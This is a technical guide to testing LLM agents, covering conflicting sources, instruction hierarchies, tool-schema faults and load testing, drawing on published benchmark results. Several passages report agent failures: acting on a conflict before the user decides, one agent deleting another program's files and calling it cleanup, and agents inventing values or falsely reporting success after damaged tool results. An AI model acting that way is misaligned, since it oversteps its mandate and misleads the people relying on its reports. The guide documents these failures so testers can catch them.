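Liu and colleagues first tested whether the method can recognize conflicts, using 2,293 claims from existing datasets. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeling model, it found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the consistent cases. Of the 23 false alarms, 13 came from a set of controversial questions, where the method wrongly flagged 16% of the 79 consistent cases. In a sample of 50 errors, 28 were mistakes in the datasets' labels.

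The researchers then had three models each write 100 short reports from sources that disagreed. About half of the claims were in conflict, and instructions to acknowledge disagreement barely helped. The most detailed instructions lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C only from 0.513 to 0.502 and raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.539 to 0.558. The researchers suspect that the metric is partly responsible. A report that attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B is balanced, but the metric's first step may split it into two one-sided claims and each would then count as a conflict. This could penalize an agent for reporting both sides, so a tester should check a few such answers by hand.

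The scores were more useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% correctly with retrieved documents. Extra instructions about using evidence raised this to 86.8%, and a second attempt after seeing the detected conflicts raised it to 89.0%. Among questions with a detected conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. ConflictScore doesn't account for the reliability of sources, so a model could get a good score by hedging between an official record and a rumor.

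### Dates, stated reliability and outside forecasts

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested which cues lead a model to follow text or numbers when they conflict, using artificial records of a risk level between 0 and 1. Each model received a series of readings, usually 16 taken a minute apart, and a written summary that pointed to the opposite answer, and had to predict whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. Exactly one source was right in every case. The study covered seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind most current agents.

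With no cue to indicate which source was right, Qwen3 models mostly followed the numbers, while Llama and Mistral relied more on the text. These results therefore show only which source the models preferred. The researchers then added three kinds of cue.

**Dates.** One source covered a more recent period and was always right. The models followed this cue more consistently than any other.

**Stated reliability.** The unreliable source was either a summary with a note about corrupted data or a series with about half of its readings missing. Accuracy dropped more than it did with dates. Missing readings don't make the remaining ones wrong, so a model had some reason to keep using them. The larger drop may partly reflect a weaker cue than dates provided.

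The most damaging input was a forecast from an external tool that had supposedly analyzed the same readings. The forecast was always wrong. Accuracy for Qwen3 and Gemma often fell close to zero when it came after the correct evidence, though Llama and Mistral were less affected. The readings usually moved by no more than about 0.1 per minute, so a model could have rejected the forecast because a sudden jump across the threshold was implausible.

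The last source generally had more influence in all of these settings. For an agent, the last source is often the latest tool result. A tester could give the hotel agent a booking record that shows a free room and an occupancy forecast that predicts none, then reverse their order.

### Text against a knowledge graph

The format of a source can also matter. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built ConflictQA, a benchmark in which either the triples or the accompanying text contain a false answer. They told 12 models that the evidence might conflict. The table shows how often some of these models gave exactly the right answer to the 802 simpler questions.

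| Model | No conflict | False triples | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 32% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 33% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86% | 30% | 53% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 38% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 8% | 52% |

False triples did more damage than false text, which suggests that the models favor short, explicit facts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning shifted them toward the text. It helped 11 of the 12 models when the triples were false, but made some weaker models worse when the text was false. In one example, GPT-4o judged a passage more reliable because of its "detailed context", although the passage was wrong about where Nixon died.

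The size of these drops partly reflects the scoring. When asked directly, GPT-4o answered the Nixon question with both cities. A customer might consider that reasonable, since the evidence gave no reason to choose between them, but exact-match scoring counts it as a failure. F1 gives partial credit, so the same answer would score 67%. With false triples, GPT-5.1 averaged 47% on F1 and 32% on exact match, so some of its failures were partly right.

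Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-stage method, in which the model lists every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing one. GPT-4o's exact matches rose from 33% to 43% when the triples were false but fell from 47% to 42% when the text was false. A method that shifts a model's reliance from one source toward the other can look like an improvement if the test contains only one kind of error.

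### Agents with contradictory records

The experiments above end with an answer, whereas KC-Bench gives agents tools and 238 tasks in which missing a conflict can lead to a harmful action. Its three domains cover false beliefs about the world, customers whose details don't match the records, and old contact information that conflicts with new. The agents' instructions state what to do in each case. In the retail domain, for instance, a customer gives an email address that belongs to an account under another name, and the agent has to resolve the mismatch before it reveals or changes anything. The table shows human-checked success rates for six of the nine models.

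| Model | False beliefs | Mismatched identity | Old against new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 38% | 67% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 51% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 51% | 80% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best result in one domain and the worst in another, so an average over all three domains would be of little use to an operator. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Because every task contains a conflict, the benchmark can't measure false alarms.

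Some agents found the right answer but abandoned it when the simulated user disagreed. In one task, the records listed a current phone number and an old one marked as not in use. Models including GPT-5.1 accepted the old number after the user insisted on it. A test with a cooperative user would have missed this failure, so the simulated user should push back at least once in some runs.

### Conflicting instructions

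An agent receives instructions from the company that runs it, from its user and sometimes from the data it reads, such as a note in a booking record to phone the guest before any change. Many developers train models to follow a hierarchy, in which the company's standing instructions (the system message) outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley (2026) found that models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of tests on average, and the user over a tool result in 69.6%.

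These rates don't show why a model follows one instruction and drops another. A system message normally comes first, has a special role in the conversation and reads like a policy, and any of the three could matter. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied each of these separately while keeping the wording fixed. They tested 14 open models, 12 of them with reasoning both on and off, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies across the 26 configurations. The tasks were small, such as naming a field in one of several styles or choosing where to save a file.

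Position had a large effect on which of two conflicting lines the replies followed. Among replies that followed one of the lines, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages. A benchmark that always adds the conflicting requirement at the end of a single instruction, as *ConInstruct* (2025) does, therefore needs a version in the opposite order.

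The hierarchy protected the operator's line in only some models. Qwen 3 models followed the operator's line over a later one in 6% to 17% of conflicts, Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models in 63% and 76%. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, all 26 configurations followed the operator's line less often when it was in the system message than when it was labeled text in a user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. One possible reason is that the system message also contains the tool definitions, so the line's position relative to them differs between the two versions.

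Stating a priority rule helped the larger models but did not make them reliable. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B obeyed numbered priorities in 98.5% of the replies that followed either instruction, but in only 87.1% when replies that followed neither were included. The study didn't test the leading commercial models, and most of its instructions were single lines, so operators should repeat the test with their own models and policies.

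At most 2.9% of replies in any configuration mentioned the conflict, according to a keyword search. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) examined this omission more closely in *Silent Arbitration*. They gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal authority, such as acting for both the buyer and the seller. When asked directly whether both roles could be satisfied, the models answered no 72% of the time. In actual tasks, only 22% of their responses stated the incompatibility, although another 36% hinted at some tension. The 72% figure is based on only eight questions, one per pair of roles, so the exact gap between recognizing the conflict and stating it is uncertain.

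The models took one side in 45% of responses and compromised in 30%. But 35% of the apparent compromises still leaned one way, according to the model that scored them. In the buyer and seller case, 48% of responses sided with the buyer and 14% with the seller. A customer who received one of these answers would have no way of knowing that the company's instructions conflicted.

When a model violates the instruction hierarchy, its written reasoning can help show why. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sorts failures by whether the model overlooked the conflict, ranked the instructions wrongly, or ranked them correctly but still produced the wrong response. A clearer priority rule might fix a wrong ranking, but it is unlikely to help when the model already ranked the instructions correctly.

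### How copies of a claim sway an answer

Three help pages may repeat an old cancellation policy while one page gives the current one. The three pages are no better evidence than one if all three are copies of the same source. Copying is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet in the same sample.

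Metales and colleagues then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, so the models had only the supplied reports to go on. The table shows how often the models accepted false claims. The last column shows the results when a note said that all ten reports were reprints of one story.

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 10 copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 51% |
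| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The two small models were much more likely to accept a claim when given three reports instead of one. They accepted it less often with ten copies than with three, partly because phi4's reasoning sometimes exceeded the length limit, which counted as not accepting the claim. The note about the copying helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the small models, and writing it required knowing that the reports were copied. The models accepted true claims about as often as false ones, so the copies made them more willing to accept claims but no better at judging them.

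No report in that experiment contradicted another. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, added the contradiction. They showed 13 open models two tables with different facts about a fictional person or place and attributed each table to a source. Most models favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They then gave the social media side an advantage in three ways:

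- Two users each posted the same table. All the models now favored the social media version.
- One user's table appeared twice. The models favored it nearly as strongly, although it had no additional source.
- One table named both users as its source. The models still favored the government.

Repeated text therefore had far more influence than the number of sources behind it. Telling models to ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training of one small model, together with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79%.

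A tester can reproduce this with the cancellation policy by including the current page once in every run and the old page once, three times or ten times. The correct result stays the same, because the current page has the later date and the company's instructions are to apply the latest policy. If more copies lower the success rate, the scaffold should remove duplicates before the agent reads them. Text matching will miss some duplicates. The detector that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions that a language model had reworded. Recording each page's source would be more reliable.

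### Noticing a conflict without stopping

In a question-answering test, a model can answer by reporting both versions without penalty, but an agent must choose one value to make a tool call. It can write that the record and the email disagree about the number of nights and still refund two nights in the same turn. A test that checks only whether the agent mentions the conflict would pass this run, even though the agent has already issued the refund.

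*Strained Coherence* (2026) defines this failure in coding agents as explicitly acknowledging a conflict in the reasoning, then taking an action that does not resolve it. The agent resolves the conflict only if it gathers information that could settle it, argues for one side or changes its plan. Merely editing the code so that the contradiction disappears does not count.

When an agent needs something that another program is already using, it often interferes with that program without waiting for the user to decide what to do. In *ClashBench* (2026), agents recognized such a conflict in 64.7% of runs under default conditions. In 65.6% of the runs where the agent reported the conflict, it interfered with the other program before the user had decided. It stopped to let the user decide in only 19.4% of those runs. One agent found that the folder it needed was in use, described the problem as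 cleanup and deleted the other program's files.

*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) found that agents often came across conflicting information early in a run but didn't follow it up. Instructions about when to stop made them escalate more often, but in most combinations of agent and dataset they also completed fewer tasks correctly. Tasks with consistent inputs therefore belong in the same test, because they show whether escalating more often makes agents worse at ordinary work.

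The order of events in the log shows whether the agent paused for an answer or only gave a warning and went ahead. For the disputed refund, the run should pass only if the agent asks its question before any call to the refund tool. The simulated customer then replies that the stay was three nights and forwards the hotel's invoice, and the agent must refund three nights exactly once. Where a wrong action would be serious, the tool itself can reject calls until the disputed field has a confirmed value. Lyu and colleagues similarly recommend leaving identity checks to ordinary software instead of the model's judgment.

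## Schema violations in tool calls and tool results

Schema violations can occur in the arguments an agent sends to a tool or in the results it receives, and ordinary software can check for both. If the arguments break the schema, the agent can usually correct them and call the tool again. If a result has missing, renamed, mistyped or truncated fields, the agent can't correct the data and can only request it again, find it elsewhere or report the problem.

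### A short schema and five violations

Suppose the tool that changes a hotel booking declares four fields and allows no others.

| Field | Type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `booking_ref` | Text | Required; two letters and four digits |
| `nights` | Whole number | Required; at least 1 |
| `bed` | Text | Optional; "single", "double" or "twin" |
| `requests` | List of text | Optional |

The lookup tool returns records in the same format, so each of these violations could occur in a call or in a result:

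| Violation | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing field | The record has no `booking_ref` |
| Renamed field | `"reference": "HT4821"` instead of `"booking_ref": "HT4821"` |
| Wrong type | `"nights": "three"` |
| Value not allowed | `"bed": "family"` |
| Truncated text | The record breaks off at `"requests": ["quiet ro` |

A truncated result can still match the schema, for example when a tool returns only 20 of a customer's 40 bookings but closes the list properly.

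### How validation works

A validator is a program that compares data with a schema. For a tool call, it works like this:

1. It parses the text, which fails if the record breaks off partway.
2. It checks that the named tool exists.
3. It checks that all required fields are present and that there are no undeclared ones. A renamed required field fails both checks.
4. It compares each value with the declared type and rules.
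5. If everything passes, the tool runs. If not, the agent receives an error that names the field and the problem.

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) altered tool definitions by adding outdated examples, renaming parameters and listing similar tools. They then tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 tasks from conversations and 200 single requests.

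| What the model received after the change | Conversations | Single requests |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| The same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| A note that the call was invalid, with a list of tools | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| The invalid call and its specific errors | 81.3% | 79.5% |

The last method also gave the model a short summary of the tool, but a separate test suggests that the summary added nothing at the repair stage. Providing it before the first attempt helped more, raising accuracy on single requests from 64% to 81%. Stronger models may have less to repair. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% when the definitions changed.

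### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents violations in the agent's calls instead of catching them afterward. The server converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every valid output, and applies it at each token:

1. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token, as usual.
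3. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token and repeats the process until the record is complete.

If A is the set of allowed tokens, an allowed token with original probability pᵢ gets the new probability

pᵢ′ = pᵢ ÷ Σ pⱼ, summed over all tokens j in A

Suppose a customer asks for a family bed, which the hotel doesn't offer. When the model reaches the `bed` field, it gives "family" a probability of 50%, "double" 30%, "twin" 15% and "single" 5%. The software excludes "family", which raises the others to 60%, 30% and 10%. The call will name an allowed bed, but the customer will get one they didn't ask for. A validator would have rejected "family", which would have given the agent a reason to ask the customer.

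Constrained decoding can still produce an incomplete call if the model reaches its output limit, and it does nothing about malformed tool results. It also depends on an up-to-date schema. If the hotel has renamed `nights` but the server still has the old grammar, every call will contain the old name.

### A valid call that changes the wrong booking

A customer with booking HT4821 asks to extend their stay from two nights to three. The agent's search returns that booking and HT4812, which belongs to another guest. The agent then calls the tool with `"booking_ref": "HT4812"` and `"nights": 3`.

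The call has the required fields, the right types and a reference in the right format, so the validator accepts it. The tool reports success, and the agent tells the customer that the stay is now three nights. Only the end-state check reveals the error, because HT4821 still has two nights and HT4812 has changed. The tool could have prevented this by also requiring the guest's surname and rejecting a mismatch.

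Wrong calls pass validation often enough to matter. In the study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 22 of Qwen's 85 wrong calls in conversations and 11 of its 84 in single requests passed validation under the altered definitions.

A tool result can also match its schema and still be false. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, replaced one field in an order record with another legal value. They then used Qwen3-8B to calculate how improbable the record was, once given only the schema and once given the whole conversation. The schema-only score detected error messages in all 53 cases but did not detect the false records. The whole-conversation score detected a false payment identifier in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct one had already appeared, but it did not consistently detect a false order status. A scaffold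 could catch some of these errors by comparing identifiers in new results with earlier ones.

### How often agents' own calls fail

Agents now rarely fail a task outright because of a malformed call. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 16 models each attempted 555 tasks, and only two of the 8,880 runs ended in an error because the agent called a tool that didn't exist. Each model had 5 to 14 failures labelled as wrong arguments and 54 to 157 labelled as wrong actions. These counts understate argument errors because the benchmark gives each failed run only one label and checks the actions first.

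Tool calls that return an error during a run are much more common. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the ThinkingBox-Bench paper, reports that ten models averaged 1.6 to 2.9 tool errors per run, or 16% to 25% of their tool calls. These figures include every kind of tool error, so schema violations may be a small part of them.

The number of errors is a poor predictor of whether the agent will succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest errors per run (1.57) but passed only 38% of its runs, while GPT-5.4 had 1.98 and passed 65%. How the agent responds to an error probably matters more.

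An agent can choose the right action but write the tool call in the wrong form. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much this matters by renaming or regrouping a benchmark's tools, then running the tasks twice. One version rejects calls that use the old form, and the other carries them out as intended, so the difference in success measures the effect of the wrong form alone. The difference was largest when all the tools were merged, mainly because Qwen3 and smaller Qwen2.5 models kept using the original tool names. Two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B had almost no failures of this kind.

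A tester should also make sure that the declared schema matches the tool, because an agent can follow an incorrect schema exactly and still fail. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) corrected parameter schemas in an existing benchmark, StableToolBench, because missing, unsupported and mistyped parameters were adding noise to the results.

### Injecting a malformed result

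To test how an agent handles schema violations in tool results, the tester damages a result before the agent receives it. The stored record should stay intact so that the end-state check still works. The tester has to choose the fault, the step where it occurs and its probability.

Injecting a fault at a fixed step makes agents easier to compare, but an agent may never call the affected tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks, and the renamed-parameter fault occurred in only 74% of the runs meant to include it. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in their benchmark, ToolMaze, by assigning a fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that whichever one the agent calls first fails.

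With random faults, longer tasks are more likely to include at least one. If each of n tool calls fails with probability q, the chance of at least one fault is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each call has a 10% chance of a fault, a two-call task has a 19% chance of at least one fault and a ten-call task has a 65% chance. When a tester compares short and long tasks at the same per-call probability, the long tasks will therefore have more faults on average.

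An injected fault must also change the tool's result. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases. Their truncation fault occurred in 307 runs but had no effect in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row. Agents gave an invented or wrong answer in 38.3% of all runs assigned to truncation, including those 84. Among the runs where truncation damaged the result, the rate could be as high as 56%.

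### Classifying the response

Suppose a customer asks for one more night, and the lookup returns the booking without `nights`. The stored value is 2.

| Response | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Finds the current length in the invoice and sets the stay to three nights | Pass |
| Safe retry | Repeats the lookup, gets the full record and sets the stay to three nights | Pass |
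| Report | Leaves the booking unchanged and explains what is missing | Pass if the value was unavailable elsewhere |
| Invented value | Assumes a one-night stay and sets it to two | Fail |
| False claim of success | Changes nothing and tells the customer the extra night is booked | Fail |

The retry is safe because it repeats a lookup, not a payment or a new booking.

A run can combine several of these responses, such as a retry followed by an invented value. The tester should log each response but score the run by how it ends. Kaynar and colleagues had two judge models sort runs into behaviors such as retry loops and fabrication, and the judges agreed on only 67% of them. They agreed on 94% when they compared each final answer with the correct one and labeled it correct, fabricated or an honestly reported failure. Programs can do much of this classification by checking the log for repeated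 lookups and the database for changes.

Wan's *APIFlow-Bench* describes a benchmark from the software company Postman that scores the repair of rejected requests separately from skills such as renewing an expired login. A run passes only if the final state and the agent's structured answer are both correct, so an agent that silently repairs a request but gives the customer the wrong answer fails.

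An agent's false claim of success may originate in the tool. In one *SSCBench* test (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a tool reported that it had changed a flight reservation but left the record as it was. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101, the agent never received evidence against the report, and it received evidence before first using the report in only 17. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation back first in all 29 of its runs and was misled once, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read it back and was misled in all 30. Testers should therefore record whether the agent checked the reservation, as well as whether its claim was true.

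### One-off errors and lasting changes

A retry can help when a result was damaged in transit, but not when the schema has permanently changed. If the hotel's system now expects `length_of_stay` instead of `nights`, an identical call will fail every time. The agent has to find the new name in the error message or the current tool definition and use it. If it can't, it should stop and report the fault.

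*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether open models choose the right next step after a tool error. After a temporary error, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the error named a value to change, the same five corrected it in 2% to 80% of cases. Woo and colleagues then had the server restate each recognized error in a new user message, with one sentence of advice. On ToolMaze's visible errors, this raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Success rose even though the software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors and the wrong advice for 3.9%. Wrong advice could make an agent keep retrying a call that can never succeed.

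To test how an agent handles a lasting change to a tool, the fault has to remain after a retry. In Kraishan's test of a renamed parameter, the tool rejects one call and then accepts the old name again, so the change is only temporary. ToolMaze includes temporary and permanent faults. Some are visible, such as an error message, and others are hidden in a valid result, such as a negative stock count. The table shows success rates for two older models with a standard prompt and one that warned about tool failures.

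| Model and prompt | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76% | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 69% | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

Making a visible fault permanent lowered both models' scores by at least 20 points. Permanence made little difference for hidden faults under the standard prompt, probably because the agents seldom noticed them and so had no reason to retry or look elsewhere.

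### Why incomplete data are more dangerous than errors

Kraishan directly measured how often models notice problems. Six models treated a renamed parameter as a problem in 91.2% of runs, but a valid result with a wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked normally, so some of the detections may have been false alarms.

In Kraishan's test, prompting two Claude models to check every result made no significant difference, whereas ToolMaze's warning helped a great deal. The type of fault may explain why the results differed. A model can recognize a negative stock count as impossible, but Kraishan's altered numbers were off by 20% to 60% and could look reasonable.

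The table combines Kaynar and colleagues' results for four agents: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Fault | Correct | Invented or wrong answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed result | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a file read returned half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs with truncated or malformed results. To check that the content of the results caused the errors, the researchers changed only what the same tool returned at the same step. Agents gave invented or wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable.

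An instruction never to invent values reduced such answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not for truncated results. When nothing in the result shows that rows are missing, the instruction gives the agent no reason to change its answer. If the tool returns the total number of records with each list, the scaffold can compare that number with the rows received and detect the missing ones.

### *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators*

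A scaffold itself can also choose how to recover from a fault. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) designed one that detects and classifies a fault, picks a matching response and verifies the outcome. It retries after a timeout, repairs invalid arguments, and requests a corrected result or tries another tool when the output is malformed. A fixed budget limits the number of attempts.

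They compared it with simpler methods on 100 artificial tasks, with seven kinds of fault and a fault probability of up to 50% at each step. Overall success was 98.8%, against 94.5% for retrying alone, but those averages include runs without any fault. The gap is much wider in runs that had one:

| Fault | Retry only | Plan again from the start | Self-healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema drift | 62.7% | 62.8% | 89.6% |
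| Malformed output | 68.8% | 71.1% | 98.2% |
| Partial response | 59.0% | 61.1% | 89.7% |
| Timeout | 62.9% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

When each method was limited to one recovery attempt, self-healing succeeded in 94.0% of runs and retrying in 85.3%, so extra attempts don't explain the gap. Removing the step that classifies faults lowered self-healing's success rate from 99.3% to 95.7%.

But the evidence for real agents is weak. The main benchmark used no language model, and the recovery rules covered the same kinds of fault that Babu and Agrawal chose to inject. That benchmark shows that matching the response to the fault helps when the diagnosis is right. When a live model chose the tools and wrote the arguments, all three methods completed all 30 of their runs, so that test couldn't show an advantage.

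The benchmark also doesn't test lasting schema changes. It draws new faults for each recovery attempt, so the drift often disappears on the second try. Retrying solved 62.7% of the schema-drift cases, which it could not have done if the new schema had stayed in place.

### Why some schema tests give near-perfect scores

The Princeton study found that performance barely dropped when tools returned the same information with fields reordered or renamed. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a flight search lists the departure first on Monday and the carrier first on Tuesday. A conventional program that reads fields by position would break, but a language model can usually still tell which value is the price. Chattopadhyay and colleagues likewise found that renaming or reordering parameters in their conversation tasks lowered Qwen3.5-9B's performance by less than 1 percentage point, while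 adding a similar tool to the list lowered it by nearly 5.

In ThinkingBox-Bench, by contrast, unrecovered tool errors and empty lookups made up 77.5% of failures. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Princeton's *Methodology* uses the retained-accuracy ratio, so an agent that passes 60% of tasks both before and after a change scores 1, even if tool errors cause all of its failures.

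How an agent recovers also depends on the fault. If a field is renamed, the agent still has all the information it needs and only has to recognize the field. After an error or an empty lookup, it has to work out what was wrong with its call, and after a silent truncation it has to notice that something is missing. A tester with a limited budget should therefore run only a few hotel tasks with `nights` renamed in the result, and many more with missing values, rejected calls and a list of 40 bookings cut to 20.

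## Running many agents at once under a fixed limit

An agent that passes every test when run alone may still fail when many copies run at once. The copies share a model server or a provider account, and often the same records, so one run can slow another, change its output or overwrite its work. The usual load test uses bounded concurrency, which caps the number of runs in progress. With a limit of 30, the tester starts 30 runs and begins another each time one ends.

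### Fixed limits and fixed arrival rates

The alternative is to start runs at a fixed rate, such as ten a minute, whether or not earlier ones have finished. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, call this an open system. Bounded concurrency is a closed system, where a new run starts only when another finishes.

*LLMRunner* (Upadhyaya and Mishra, 2026) favors closed tests for chat services, in which each simulated user sends a message, waits for the reply, pauses as if to read it and then sends the next message. This is usually realistic within a conversation, but new customers don't wait for other people's conversations to end. A realistic test of the hotel agent would therefore start new conversations at a fixed average rate and make each simulated customer wait for replies.

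Little's law connects the two kinds of test:

runs in progress = arrival rate × average duration

Little's law applies to long-run averages, provided runs finish as fast as new ones arrive. If ten customers a minute contact the hotel agent and each run takes three minutes, 30 runs are in progress on average. A test with a limit of 30 reproduces that load.

Suppose the server then slows down and each run takes five minutes. If ten runs arrive each minute, the number in progress rises to 50, which may slow the server further. In the test with a limit of 30, the rate instead falls to 30 ÷ 5 = 6 runs a minute, so the tester sees five-minute runs but not the further slowdown that 50 runs at once might cause.

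Customers of a real service with the same limit would wait much longer. Ten would still arrive each minute, but the agent could handle only six, so the queue would grow by four a minute. After an hour, 240 people would be waiting, and the next to arrive would wait 40 minutes before their run started.

*Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (Chandrasekar and Kramberger, 2026) criticizes bounded concurrency for this reason. It argues that bounded concurrency caps the arrival rate and so hides the latency spikes that unrestricted traffic would cause. It recommends raising the arrival rate in steps until the server can't keep up. Both researchers work at Google and promote their own testing tool, but the criticism follows from Little's law whichever tool is used.

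Fixed-rate tests can also mislead if the program that sends the requests is too slow. Chandrasekar and Kramberger set several tools to send 1,000 requests a second to a simulated server that added almost no delay. Two common tools reached only 146 and 443 requests a second, and such tools added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of delay that a tester could have blamed on the server. Few agent tests need that many requests, but testers can easily compare the rate achieved with the rate requested.

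Bounded concurrency is still better for some purposes. It matches batch work, such as an agent processing 5,000 old support tickets overnight. It also keeps the number of simultaneous runs constant, which makes it easier to measure how that number affects the results.

### Changes in the output

Load can change what a model writes, because the server's rounding depends on how it batches requests. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested this on public documents about blood glucose meters. The model had to label a requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine, based on the documents, and quote its evidence. Eight senders submitted 70 prompts concurrently to one server, five times each. The table shows the number of prompts for which at least one of the five runs differed.

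| Model | Batch invariance | Prompts | Any difference in output | Different passages cited | Different label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 70 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 57 | 50 | 24 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 70 | 69 | 18 | 12 |

Only 57 prompts fit in Qwen3-32B's context window. Qwen3.8-27B could not run in batch-invariant mode. For Gemma, batch-invariant mode lengthened the run by 18%, from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes.

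Most of the differences were harmless changes of wording, but a changed label means at least one of the five answers was wrong. Suzuki measured only reproducibility, not how often the stable answers were right. Suzuki also didn't run requests one at a time with batch invariance off, so the test doesn't show how much of the variation came from load. Suzuki added the test partway through the study and works for the company that sells the assessment software. The result still agrees with the Thinking Machines experiment, in which batch invariance also removed all variation.

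A second experiment shows that testing requests one at a time can miss changes that appear under concurrent load. Suzuki lowered the number of prompt tokens that the server processes in one step from 16,600 to 4,096, with batch invariance still on. With one request at a time, all 776 outputs stayed the same. With eight at a time, 114 outputs changed in one run and 122 in another, and with sixteen, 167 changed. The server was splitting long prompts differently depending on which other requests were present.

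### Slower answers and missed deadlines

A busy server can produce more text in total while each request takes longer. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. The model had to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, and the software automatically rejected a sample if no valid answer arrived within 45 seconds. The researchers sent bursts of 8 or 56 simultaneous requests.

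| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total server output (tokens per second) | 140 | 438 |
| Speed of each answer with reasoning (tokens per second) | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Average wait for an answer with reasoning | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Answers with reasoning that were valid and on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Answers without reasoning that were on time | 100% | 100% |

An operator who watched only total output would have seen it triple. The drop in on-time answers comes from the length of the reasoning. If the first token appears t₀ seconds after the burst begins and the server then generates r tokens per second, an answer can meet a deadline of s seconds only if its length n satisfies

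n ≤ r × (s − t₀)

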